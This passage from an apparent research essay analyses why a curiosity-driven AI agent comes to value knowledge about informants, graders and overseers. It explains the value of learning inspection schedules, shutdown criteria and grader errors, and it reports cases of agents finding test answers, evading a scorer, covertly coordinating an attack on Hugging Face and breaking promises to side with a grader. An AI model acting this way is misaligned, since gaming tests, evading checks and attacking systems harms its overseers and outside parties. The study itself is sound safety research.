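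The result also shows how much depends on the wording of the target question. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. An agent that was already 99 per cent sure had only 0.081 bits left to gain, and its curiosity would have ended once it had the proof. An agent rewarded for understanding why the hypothesis is true would still have most of its work to do. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł's complaint that the proof does not answer that question at all. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a draft guide for human readers that runs to 265 pages and still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

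### A detector that can be wrong

Even an agent that only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has to trust the program that checked the proof, and that program is an instrument that might be faulty. We can use the three-bit example to calculate how far such doubts can lead. The q = 0.1 instrument has just shown 1, so the agent is 90 per cent sure that Z is 1 and has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. The agent can't inspect the instrument itself, but it has the diagnostic program, which detects faults and is wrong one time in ten.

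The detector will report a fault 18 per cent of the time. Half of these reports are real faults (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) and half are false alarms (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), so a report of a fault leaves the agent at 50 per cent, with a full bit of doubt. The other 82 per cent of the time, the detector reports that the instrument is sound. It has then missed a real fault in only 0.01 of the 0.82, or 1.2 per cent of these cases, which leaves 0.095 bits. The average doubt after the report is

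0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095 = 0.258 bits,

which is why the report is worth 0.211 bits and learning whether the detector erred is worth the other 0.258. These are averages. After an alarm, knowing whether the detector erred is worth a whole bit, and after an all-clear it is worth less than a tenth of one.

The agent could also have a second detector that reports whether the first was right, a third that reports whether the second was right, and so on, each wrong one time in ten.

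| | Bits gained about Z | Doubt remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| First detector | 0.211 | 0.258 |
| Second detector | 0.120 | 0.138 |
| Third detector | 0.060 | 0.078 |
| Fourth detector | 0.035 | 0.043 |

The gains so far total 0.957 bits, and they can't exceed the one bit at stake, however long the chain grows. Once the agent has all the reports, only two explanations fit them. Either a particular set of devices erred, or all the other devices did. The reports therefore work like votes, and each detector adds exactly as much information as a reading from one more independent instrument of the same quality. If new readings require fewer resources than detectors, the agent will take new readings and lose interest in the old instrument.

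The number of detectors the agent acquires depends on how much reward it must give up for each one. If it has to decide in advance, it acquires two at 0.1 units of reward each, six at 0.01, and ten at 0.001. If it gives up nothing, one more detector is always useful. As in the chain of comparisons, the number of outside facts relevant to a single bit therefore has no fixed limit, though it grows slowly, by about four detectors for every tenfold drop in the reward given up per detector.

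The agent's doubt never quite reaches zero unless it starts out certain that some device is perfect. Lindley, the statistician behind the information-gain measure, advised against such certainty about anything except logical truths. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that an AI told to make a million paperclips might never stop working, because it could never be entirely sure that it had succeeded.

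The calculation assumes that the devices err independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that reverses the reading and that no detector in the chain can detect. Adding more of these detectors then cannot reduce the agent's uncertainty below 0.081 bits. To reduce it further, the agent needs a different kind of knowledge, about whatever the devices have in common.

Mathematicians went through much the same steps with the Riemann proof. Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that users also run important proofs through checkers written by other people, hoping that no two programs share a bug. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked.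 Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 modules of the proof, compared 8,322 library files byte for byte with the official copies, and ran two independently written checkers on the whole proof.

Separate checkers could still share a mistake in Lean's logic, so the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory. The communities stopped at that assumption and declared full confidence a day after Alpöge's announcement. They spent part of that day comparing library files, which did not require them to care about the files for their own sake.

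Most results get less attention than this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out the tests that an AI-written Lean proof should pass before anyone relies on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the tests on these.

### When the agent stops

When the agent decides whether to seek further facts, it weighs their value against only the reward it would lose by getting them. In Minsky's story, using up the solar system does not lower the machine's score, so the machine has a reason to do it even for a tiny improvement in its chances of success. The general arguments that most goals favour gaining knowledge and power therefore apply to the machine, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) extends these arguments to curiosity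 itself.

Time also matters, but only if the agent has something else to do with it. Suppose an agent has an endless supply of one-bit questions, each with its own q = 0.1 instrument and detector, and every reading or detector report takes an hour. If the agent takes one reading per question and moves on, it gains 0.531 bits an hour. If it also consults the detector each time, it gains 0.742 bits in two hours, or 0.371 an hour, so it will ignore the detectors. The biologist Eric Charnov proposed a similar rule for foraging animals in 1976, that they should leave a patch when its yield drops to the average for the surroundings. An agent with only one question has no better use for the second hour, so it will consult the detector. Narrowing an agent's curiosity can therefore increase its interest in its instruments.

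The opposite can happen when many questions share an instrument. Suppose a thousand questions depend on one instrument with a single lasting fault, and the designers reward each question separately. Knowing about the fault is then worth 469 units, compared with 0.469 for one question. An agent with a broad subject would skip a check that helps with only one answer, but it would put a lot of effort into general tools.

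Some facts are useless to an agent because they would change neither its conclusions nor its next step. For an agent computing digits of π, the price of electricity matters because it affects how many digits the agent can afford to compute, even though it is not evidence about what those digits are. Football results are useless to this agent unless it can pay for its electricity by betting on them.

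### Evidence from anywhere, and answers that are good enough

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor generalized this difficulty to science as a whole. He argued that evidence for a hypothesis may come from anything we know, so botany could bear on astronomy if someone found a way to connect them. He contrasted this with perception, which he argued works with a restricted store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal even after you have measured them.

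An agent curious only about the Sun can have a use for tree rings. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sudden rise in radioactive carbon in the rings of Japanese cedars from the years 774 and 775, which many researchers now attribute to an enormous solar storm.

Fodor's claim is strong evidence that designers can't list in advance the subjects an agent will never need. But it concerns where evidence may lie, not how much of it a question requires. The cedars helped because they preserved evidence about the Sun, but most facts about plants have no value to a solar physicist. Searching for unexpected connections also takes effort, and Fodor thought it a mystery how people decide what is relevant without looking through everything they know.

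Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy point out in *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) that learning the best possible course of action may require far more information than learning an acceptable one. Suppose a thousand slot machines have payout rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one try reveals a machine's rate. You have to try nearly all of them to be sure of finding the best machine, but only about ten to find one in the top tenth.

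Arumugam and Van Roy use a branch of information theory called rate–distortion theory, which calculates how much detail one can throw away for a given loss of quality. Let W be the unknown world and T what the agent sets out to learn. The least the agent must learn is

R(D) = min I(W; T), over all T with an expected loss of at most D,

where I(W; T) is the information that T contains about W, in bits. The designer uses a single number to set how much the agent should care about loss compared with information, and the agent then works out its own learning target. In *Deciding What to Model* (2022), they applied the same approach to world models. An agent can aim for a simplified model that leaves out much of its environment, so long as plans made with it come out nearly as well.

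If the loss for our question about Z is the chance of a wrong answer, the formula becomes R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. Certainty requires one full bit, and being right 99 per cent of the time requires 0.919 bits. Being right 90 per cent of the time requires 0.531 bits, which is exactly what the q = 0.1 instrument provides. An agent satisfied with 90 per cent accuracy takes the instrument's reading and has no further use for the detector or anything behind it.

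This is the best argument that the demand for outside knowledge can stay small even if evidence may come from anywhere, but it depends on the agent's objective. Arumugam and Van Roy's agents are rewarded for acting well, and the designer sets how much loss they tolerate. The restricted curiosity reward has no such tolerance, and the agent still earns reward for every fraction of a bit.

An agent with a tolerance must also be able to tell when it has met that tolerance. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its instrument has q = 0.1 or q = 0.5, and thinks the two equally likely. A reading leaves it only 70 per cent sure of Z. To reach 90 per cent, it has to learn more about the instrument or find other evidence.

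### What changes as the agent becomes more capable

A more capable agent finds causes for more of what looked like noise, and it may notice that a tree contains a record of the Sun. It can probably also find things out with fewer resources. In the chain of detectors, cutting the price from 0.1 to 0.001 units raised the number the agent bought from two to ten.

But a capable agent also needs less help, because it gets more out of the evidence it already has and can find methods that make resources unnecessary. Once someone could prove the Riemann hypothesis, there was no need to check zeros by supercomputer to find out whether it was true. Rubinstein was already checking a shortened version of the proof five days after the announcement. As detectors require fewer resources, the agent that uses them also learns more about the outside world while giving up less. Two detectors at 0.1 units each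 take 0.2 units in total, while ten at 0.001 take 0.01.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the question. For a single question with a reachable answer, the demand for outside knowledge should rise and then fall as agents become more capable. A very simple agent doesn't suspect its instrument, a more capable one investigates everything that could have gone wrong with it, and an even more capable one thinks of an experiment that settles the matter. For the digits of π, the demand probably won't fall, because every digit is worth the same 3.32 bits and a more efficient method makes more digits worth computing. Similarly, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. A whole subject, such as the chemistry of solar cells, is probably more like π, since answering one question usually raises others.

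Capability also can't replace every outside fact. An agent might work out how a material should behave, but it can't deduce the result of a measurement that a chemist has kept private. If its question depends on that result, it has to get it from the chemist or repeat the experiment.

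## Why a narrow question leads to knowledge of other people's minds

A chemist may keep a measurement private because she is waiting to publish it, or because she works for a company that wants a patent. An agent that is curious only about solar cells gets no reward for knowing her reason. But if she would show the result to a co-author and not to a stranger, whether the agent ever sees it depends on that reason.

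People hold unpublished data, report what they have seen, run the laboratories and decide who may use the equipment. Often they also wrote the agent's question, with some purpose in mind. Knowledge about people is therefore useful to the agent, though it doesn't always need to know them well.

### An informant is an instrument with an unknown setting

Suppose that the chemist knows Z, which is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that she reports it falsely with probability 0.2. For the agent, she is a faulty instrument with q = 0.2. After her report the agent's remaining uncertainty is

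H(0.2) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.722 bits.

The report is therefore worth 0.278 bits, and knowing whether it is false is worth another 0.722, so the agent has more to gain from understanding the chemist than from her report alone. Understanding a source's psychology becomes more valuable as the source becomes less reliable, until its reports are no better than coin tosses. If the source is wrong more than half the time, the agent can reverse its reports, as it can with the instrument.

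A person who misleads someone usually has a reason, unlike a broken instrument. Let Z = 1 mean that a new solar cell will last twenty years, and suppose that the chemist's employer sells it. There is a 40 per cent chance that she has a bonus tied to sales, in which case she says 1 whatever the truth is. Otherwise she is honest. She still misleads the agent one time in five, but only by saying 1 when the truth is 0. The agent can therefore be certain when she says 0, but only 71 per cent sure when she says 1. Because the agent knows what motive she might have, her report is worth 0.396 bits on average instead of 0.278.

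Finding out whether she has the bonus is worth another 0.204 bits. That is much less than 0.722, because the bonus shows only that she would have said 1 anyway, and the cell may still last twenty years. Most of what an agent can learn about someone's character or circumstances likewise helps it decide how far to trust a report, without revealing whether the report is true.

An agent with several informants learns about them as it learns about Z. Suppose three chemists each report falsely with probability 0.2, independently of one another, and two say 1 while the third says 0. The agent should be 80 per cent sure that Z is 1, and therefore 80 per cent sure that the third chemist reported falsely. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) uses this connection in an algorithm for groups of AI agents answering questions that have no answer key. The agents' answers suggest which value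 is true, and that value suggests which agents are reliable. The algorithm can rank the agents by reliability, but it can't determine how often each is right.

Older methods of this kind assume that informants err independently. If the two chemists who agreed had both got their answer from the same colleague, their reports would count as one, and the agent would be back at 50 per cent. It therefore helps the agent to know who talks to whom.

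### How well language models judge their informants

An ideal agent would want all this knowledge. Recent experiments suggest that language models can often work out an informant's motives but make surprisingly little use of this ability.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a counting task. Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and had to work out how many more there were of one colour than the other. The second player had harder pictures with the same answers, and could revise its guess after seeing a number from the first. This number was either advice the first player had chosen to give or the first player's real answer, which the second had "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved further when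 the rewards made the players partners than when they made them rivals.

The next experiment varied who was giving a recommendation, from a stranger to a lover, and how much that person would earn by it, from nothing to $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with a formula in which the speaker cares about

λ × (the listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's own reward),

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, between 0 and 1. A rational listener works backwards from the recommendation to how good the product is likely to be. Given each model's own ratings of the speakers' benevolence and incentives, the judgements of four large models correlated with the formula at about 0.8 to 0.9. Three models trained for step-by-step reasoning did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72. On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlations for the three models tested fell below 0.2.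 Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the best of them to only 0.31.

These are older models, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as finding the best offer among listings that included a real scam. Another model advised them, with instructions either to help or to mislead. Helpful advice raised the share of tasks solved by 19.9 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6.

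The models could nevertheless tell helpful advice from malicious advice. When the experimenters asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, the average was 0.537 for helpful advice and −0.473 for malicious advice. Robinson and colleagues then wrote a program that converts a rating v into a probability of (1 + v)/2 that the adviser means well, assuming the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand. A rating of −0.5, for example, gives a 25 per cent chance of good intentions. The program moves its running estimate of the adviser part of the way towards that figure, and weighs the advice against what the model would have done alone. This recovered 36.4 of the points lost to malicious advice, twice as many as a simple warning did. But it lost 17.2 points when the adviser was honest, because the models then ignored some good advice.

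Very small models can trust an informant too much even when they are told how reliable it is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions with four options. A hint from a source that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a random guess, and one from a source that is never right should rule out the option it names. Two models with about two billion parameters moved towards the hinted option in both cases.

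The fault can also spread between agents. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of language models pooled partial evidence to recover a fact. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence was enough to make a group fail, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the deceiver had left.

None of these models had a curiosity reward, so the experiments don't measure how strongly such a reward would drive an agent to study its informants. They show that knowledge about informants is valuable, since so many points depended on it, and that a model can have this knowledge without acting on it. Training that rewarded correct answers in a world with dishonest sources would presumably lead models to act on it much more often.

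### The case for systems that do not model people

An agent that understands its informants also understands something about its designers, who are people too. In 2019 Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that do without models of people. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie", an AI that avoids modelling minds in detail, is a related idea.)

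Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a system that designs a city's transport network. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good to them. This is decent evidence that the designs are good if the system knows nothing about people, because it could not have aimed at looking good. A system that models people may instead have found designs that appeal to the developers more than they serve passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is no longer good evidence of what the student knows.

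Suppose, for example, that one design in ten is good and that the judges approve every good design. If they also mistakenly approve 5 per cent of bad ones, an approved design has a 69 per cent chance of being good. If the system knows the judges well enough to get half of its bad designs past them, that chance drops to 18 per cent.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Developers who keep rejecting and repairing a system until its designs pass also select for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker.

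They also worry about bugs. A system with a good psychological model can predict which mistakes its supervisors are likely to make and how they will respond to what it does. Modelling people is therefore "very close to human manipulation in design space", and a small error in building the system could turn modelling into manipulation. Errors in the goal also do more harm. If a programmer accidentally reverses the goal's sign, a puzzle-solver fails at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences pursues whatever people least want.

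For an agent with restricted curiosity, the argument about audits is weaker than the argument about manipulation. The agent's reward depends on what it learns about Z, not on whether anyone likes its reports, so it has no direct reason to seek approval. But after studying a hundred informants, it would know much of what it needed to mislead a judge if it ever had a reason to.

Keeping an agent ignorant of people also means giving up human oversight of its thinking. If developers reward an agent only for results, such as a working solar cell, it learns little about people, but it may reach those results by reasoning that nobody would have approved. Rewarding it for reasoning well would teach it what its judges consider good reasoning and what they tend to notice.

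In return, the developers can inspect the agent more easily, because checking whether it is thinking about people at all is probably simpler than checking whether its thoughts about them are manipulative. The agent's ignorance of people also offers protection while it is only somewhat more capable than they are. A far more capable agent that needed resources for its question could learn about people quickly, and its developers would never have shaped how it reasons about them. For that agent, giving up oversight looks like the worse choice.

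### What a puzzle reveals about its author

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models may be hard to avoid, because even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. For example, an exam candidate might have to find an angle in a triangle, in whole degrees, without a calculator. There are 179 possibilities, or 7.48 bits of uncertainty. But a fair examiner wouldn't set a problem that needs the sine of 73°, so the answer is probably 30, 45, 60, 90, 120, 135 or 150 degrees. If those seven are equally likely, only 2.81 bits remain, and the candidate has gained 4.68 bits about the angle by considering the examiner, before doing any geometry.

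A reward for learning the angle in a geometry puzzle would be the same for each bit of information, whether the agent gained it through geometry or by inferring what the examiner would consider fair. An agent that solves thousands of these puzzles will therefore tend to learn what examiners consider fair, even if no person appears in any of them.

Language models already do something similar. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent right on school science questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right. The researchers read the written reasoning of three models and found that the models sometimes tried to reconstruct the missing question. When the model's final answer was right, the reconstruction matched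 the real question 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the answer was wrong. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, although none of the reconstructions repeated a question word for word.

Given the options of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belonged in a kitchen. This was the correct answer, though the question was about which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and was wrong. It had learned that question writers often make the correct option stand out, which helps only when the writer does so. The same sort of inference lets some agents reason about who is testing them.

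An agent can infer less about the answer from a question about nature than from an exam question. No examiner chose how long a solar cell lasts, so knowing what examiners like won't help the agent predict it. But someone chose to ask the question and gave the agent a particular budget and set of instruments, which suggests that they thought the question was open and the resources sufficient to answer it.

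### Reading, predicting and influencing

Knowing what people have written, predicting what they will say, and knowing how to influence them are different kinds of knowledge. Nearly every scientific question requires knowing what people have written, because most of the evidence is in papers and databases. Prediction becomes useful when the agent has to judge testimony. To decide how much to trust the chemist's "1", the agent must estimate how likely she would be to say 1 if Z were 0. This prediction concerns one person on one subject and requires no general theory of human nature, although an agent that consults many people may find a general theory the most efficient way to make such predictions.

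Some kinds of influence, however, would destroy the evidence. If the agent talks the chemist into saying that Z is 1, her statement contains no information about Z. A curious agent, unlike one rewarded for getting her to agree, therefore has a reason to avoid leading questions.

The agent can learn more by influencing whether she speaks and how honestly. If a promise of confidentiality cuts her chance of reporting falsely from 0.2 to 0.05, her report provides 0.714 bits, a gain of 0.436. If she would otherwise say nothing, the agent has no report to interpret, however well it understands her, and persuading her to speak truthfully provides the whole bit. Persuading a laboratory director to let the agent run a decisive experiment does the same. *NewsInterview* (2024) presents a game in which a language model interviews a simulated news source and earns a reward for each item of information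 it extracts. How much the source reveals depends on how well the interviewer has persuaded it.

The agent can get an answer decently by promising confidentiality, and often just by asking politely. But its reward formula has no term for decency, so if a promise and a threat worked equally well, the agent would choose whichever reduced its reward less.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that an agent which has learned only to predict people may also be able to influence them. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policies by revealing facts about the policies. Revealing everything makes the target choose a different policy, so the persuader has to know what the target already knows and values. When the target was a strictly rational program and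 the persuader had to ask about these things, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, succeeded 6 per cent of the time and people succeeded 29 per cent of the time. When the game displayed the target's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded 65 per cent of the time and people 22 per cent.

When human volunteers then played the target, o3 again had to find out what they knew and valued, but it succeeded in 51 per cent of its 43 games, up from 6 per cent. Human persuaders succeeded in 34 per cent. The difference between o3 and the human persuaders could be chance, but o3's improvement is too large to be. It seems to have persuaded people with general rhetoric, without working out what each of them thought. An agent can learn rhetoric from text, so limiting it to what people have written may not stop it from influencing them.

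Influence helps the agent most directly when Z is not yet settled. Suppose the agent is curious about whether a manufacturer will adopt a new type of solar cell, and thinks both outcomes equally likely. It can study the company and become a little more certain. Or it can persuade the company to adopt the cell, which may remove all its uncertainty because it caused the outcome itself. Designers can avoid this particular incentive by asking only about facts that nobody can change, such as how a given material behaved in a past experiment.

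## Why a narrow question leads to knowledge of the agent's overseers

An agent that asks only about a past experiment still depends on its overseers, meaning any people or programs that approve, score, correct or can stop it. Overseers decide whether it may open the archive, judge its answer, and can end the project before it reaches an answer.

The agent studied the chemist because she knew something about Z. An overseer may know nothing about Z, but its decisions affect what the agent gets to observe, so knowing how the overseer decides is useful to the agent.

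### Two requests and one approval

Let Z again be whether a new solar cell will last twenty years, with both answers equally likely. The agent could test a sample in a heat chamber or under a powerful lamp, and either experiment would settle Z. The laboratory's director has to approve the experiment, and the agent may make only one request. The director's rule allows one of the experiments and forbids the other, but the agent has no idea which.

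If the agent guesses, it has an even chance of picking the experiment that the director would approve. Its expected gain is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

If the agent knows the rule, it asks for the right experiment and gains 1 bit. Knowing the rule is therefore worth 0.5 units of reward, even though the rule provides no evidence about solar cells. An agent that knew everything about the director but had run no experiments would still consider both values of Z equally likely. Unlike the fault in the instrument, the rule affects only what the agent can do next, just as the price of electricity does for the agent that computes digits of π.

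If the director would approve only one of ten possible experiments, the agent would need 3.32 bits of knowledge about the director to identify it. That knowledge would raise the agent's expected information gain about Z from 0.1 bits to 1 bit.

The value of knowing the rule also depends on whether the agent can try again after a refusal. Suppose it can make the other request one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. Guessing is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95, so knowing the rule adds only 0.05. If the director explains the rule to anyone who asks, the agent has nothing to investigate. Designers give an agent the strongest reason to study its overseer when they keep the criteria secret and allow only one attempt.

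### Overseers who stop the work or mark the answer

An overseer who can end the project matters most to an agent whose question never ends. Suppose that the agent computing digits of π has a 10 per cent chance each evening that its overseer will shut it down for good. It can expect to work for 10 days. If it learns what makes the overseer end projects, and can halve that chance by behaving differently, it can expect 20 days and twice as many digits. The one-bit question about the solar cell offers much less. An agent one day away from the answer, with the same 10 per cent chance of a shutdown before then, can gain at most 0.1 units by preventing it. (A limit on how far ahead the agent plans would also shrink the gain from extra days.)

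Grading the agent's answers can also give it a reason to learn about errors in the grader's records. The formula for restricted curiosity calculates reward from the agent's own uncertainty about Z. In practice, designers may find it easier to ask the agent for a probability and have a grader score it against a recorded answer, using the logarithmic score from the earlier example. Suppose the recorded answer is wrong one time in ten, and the agent knows the true value of Z with certainty. It does best by giving the true value a probability of 90 per cent, which scores −0.469 on average. If it also knew whether the record was wrong, it could match the record every time and score 0.

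Knowing about the grader's error is therefore worth 0.469 units, the same amount the agent would have given up to check the q = 0.1 instrument. Checking the instrument made the agent's answer more accurate, but knowing about the grader's error leads it to give a false answer whenever the record is false. The agent is now curious about the grader's record, although its designers meant to make it curious about Z.

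### What an interest in the rule reveals

Suppose the director's rule allows the heat chamber and forbids the lamp. An agent that intends to comply and one that intends to evade the rule both need to know it to get their requests approved. Both learn the rule and ask for the heat chamber, but the second agent then uses the lamp. If both kinds of agent would read through old approvals equally often, the director can't tell which kind an agent is by seeing it read them.

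Other facts better distinguish an agent willing to break the rule from one that isn't. In a modified example, the heat chamber gives only 0.531 bits about Z, while the forbidden lamp reveals Z completely. On half of all days, a technician inspects the equipment before a run and cancels any forbidden experiment. An agent that is willing to break the rule but can't predict the inspections expects 0.5 bits from the lamp, so it prefers the heat chamber. If it knew the technician's schedule, it would use the lamp on days without an inspection, so the schedule is worth about 0.23 units to it. The schedule is worth nothing to an agent that would never use the lamp, because that agent would do the same thing either way.

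Wanting to know whether anyone checks is therefore stronger evidence of bad intent than wanting to know the rule. It isn't conclusive, since an honest agent might want the technician's help.

OpenAI has studied this kind of interest in language models under the name "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. Metagaming became more common in o3 and newer models during part of their capabilities training, and the increase appeared in alignment tests, ability tests and games. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay critical of this work, quotes the researchers' view that metagaming does no harm in itself. The researchers also say that a model would need it to get round monitoring. Similarly, knowing the director's rule does no harm in itself, but an agent would need that knowledge to get round the rule.

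### A search agent that went looking for its test

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it as a team of agents, one of which delegated the searching to the others. In March 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* corrected the result after a closer check found 11 unintended solutions. In most of these, Claude had come across leaked answers. In two, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, Claude had inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the answers.

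Claude first tried to find the answers by legitimate searching. On one of the two questions, it processed about 30 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) in twelve languages, and hundreds of searches failed. The question was so oddly specific that Claude began to suspect somebody had made it up. It considered that the question might have no answer and might be meant to test whether an AI would admit defeat. It then went through the tests it knew of until it found the one that contained the question. It used an ordinary web search to check one of the answers it obtained this way, and submitted the other without checking it.

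Repeated failure would give an agent reason to turn its attention to whoever set the question. Suppose an agent starts out 80 per cent sure that the answer is on the web and that, if it is, each search has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. After 300 failures, the agent should be only 16 per cent sure that the answer is there, and the next search's chance of success will have fallen from 0.8 per cent to 0.16 per cent. If each attempt to learn about the test has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing the answer, investigating the test was the worse choice at the start but is now about three times as likely to produce the answer as another search.

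Claude tried this strategy on only 18 of 1,266 questions, or 1.4 per cent, and failed on 16 of them. On four questions it looked for the test instead of researching the question, and never gave a usable answer. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 flagged questions again, Claude got 8 of them right, and its score on the whole test dropped only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Nobody had told Claude to avoid test material, and Anthropic doesn't classify the episode as an alignment failure. But the episode does show that an agent given a narrow question can learn about its testers without being told to.

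### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

A much larger case followed in July 2026 during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

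The investigators took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had AI agents classify their reasons. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
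| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts was the main motive for about 30. METR warns that nobody had time to check the classification in detail and that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figures cover only agents that had already joined an attack, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the tens of thousands ever became interested in the scorer.

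The agents were wrong about how they would be scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any of their tasks without doing the task. They did not submit it because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of what each agent had done. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks immediately. Instead, they spent days investigating and trying to deceive an overseer that did not exist. If they had known how the scoring worked, they would probably have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would have cheated sooner.

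This resembles the agent that wants the technician's schedule. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, so they already knew the rule and were investigating how anyone would catch them breaking it. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were trying to fool the scorer, so the investigators didn't have to infer this from the agents' interest alone. The agents were nearly always trying to fool a program. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary with the same title that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

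Some of the agents also tried to get the same information legitimately. Several requested access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few got it. Another considered sending a dataset's owner a polite email but worried that this might count as manipulation, so it first asked the other agents for their consent.

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so no agent could use what its own scoring revealed. Some nevertheless submitted early, or risked failing their task in other ways, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. This doesn't fit the simple account of knowledge as a means to the agent's own success. Several of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose. But they also mentioned helping the group in their reasoning, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate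 in some cases.

Impossible tasks also played a large part. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. OpenAI's report found that the agents had concluded some tasks were impossible and that this seems to have motivated the cheating, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's list of main causes, which includes "persistence on seemingly impossible tasks" and agents taking on one another's goals.

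### Siding with the grader

Neither case shows whether training itself makes agents care more about their overseers. This is hard to find out because an agent trying to do what its developers intend and an agent trying to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two aims by changing what a model believed.

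They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain style of code, f, while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. Neither set of documents described how an AI behaves, so the models had nothing to imitate. The measure is the difference

(rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't).

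A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The opposition between the authorities matters because, in a pilot with documents about only one authority, models tended to assume the others wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one training run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. When the documents set those three against one another instead, the differences changed comparatively little from version to version.

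The same method works for honesty. In one task the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can then finish the work only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the model's beliefs about its grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

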